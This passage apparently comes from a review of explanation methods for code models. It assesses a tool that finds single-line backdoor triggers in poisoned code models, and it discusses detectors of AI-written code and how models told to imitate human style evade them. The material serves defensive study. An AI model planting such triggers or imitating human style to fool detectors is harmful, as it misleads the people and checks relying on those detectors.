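The detection rate is nearly perfect mostly because Hussain and colleagues used only test inputs where the trigger had changed the model's answer. Deleting the trigger line restores the original program, so the answer must change back, and the tool only has to identify that line as the most unusual one. This selection is reasonable, because a trigger that doesn't change the answer does no harm. But the detection rate shows little about how well the tool would work on other kinds of trigger, and the researchers tested only single-line triggers.

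Each false alarm is a clean input for which deleting one line changes the model's answer. For clone detection, this happened with most pairs of methods, even though the models were at least 95% accurate. For defect detection, 39% of the false alarms pointed to a lone curly brace, usually a closing one. Deleting it leaves code that doesn't parse, so the model may be reacting to the broken syntax. Ignoring braces raised the average F1 on this task from 74% to 82%, though the tool then missed a few more real triggers for CodeT5 and BART.

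Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, but triggers would presumably be rare in practice. If one input in a thousand had one, the best version for CodeBERT (the quartile method, ignoring braces) would report it along with about 270 clean inputs. Hussain and colleagues expect a person to check each reported line, for example by looking for code that has no effect. Many compilers already warn about unused variables, so for this kind of trigger a compiler could do part of that work, or list suspicious lines without running the model.

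The tool takes about 3.5 seconds for a C function of 55 lines and six seconds for a pair of Java methods with 68 lines. ONION, an older method for ordinary text, removes one word at a time and looks for the word whose removal makes the sentence much more predictable to a separate language model. It can therefore detect a word that doesn't belong even if the suspect model's answer stays the same, but it requires that separate model.

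### Checking detectors of AI-written code

Teachers and employers want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a program. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors of 149 and 396 million parameters to tell them, using more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, with output from 43 models. The detectors recognise code written by a person, by a model, by both together, or by a model deliberately imitating a person.

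Explanations are harder to check for detectors of AI-written code than for vulnerability detectors, because the evidence is a program's overall style rather than any particular line. Early detectors worked fairly well with simple statistics, such as the number of lines, the depth of the syntax tree and the length of names. If an attribution method highlights comments, punctuation and blank lines, the detector may be using a real difference in how people and models write. In a vulnerability detector, the same explanation would be a clear sign of a shortcut.

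These features may still reflect how the researchers made the dataset. For some samples, Orel and colleagues gave a language model the comment that described a human function and asked for matching code. The comments in the generated code could depend on the prompt as much as on the model's habits. A detector that learned to use differences in comments would do well on test data made the same way, but worse on code from a student who prompted the model differently. Orel and colleagues found that existing detectors generalise poorly to languages and kinds of code outside their training data.

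Stylistic features are also easy to change. Most detectors failed when a model was told to write like a human or had been trained further to produce more human-like code. Adding a modest number of samples of this code to the detectors' training data largely solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This may also change which features explain a detector's decisions, because comments and spacing are less useful to a detector trained on AI-written code that imitates human habits.

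An auditor could test the highlighted features the way Rabin and colleagues tested variable names. Removing the comments and running an automatic formatter doesn't change what the program does or who wrote it. If the label changes from "AI-generated" to "human", the original decision depended on formatting that a student's editor could have added or removed.
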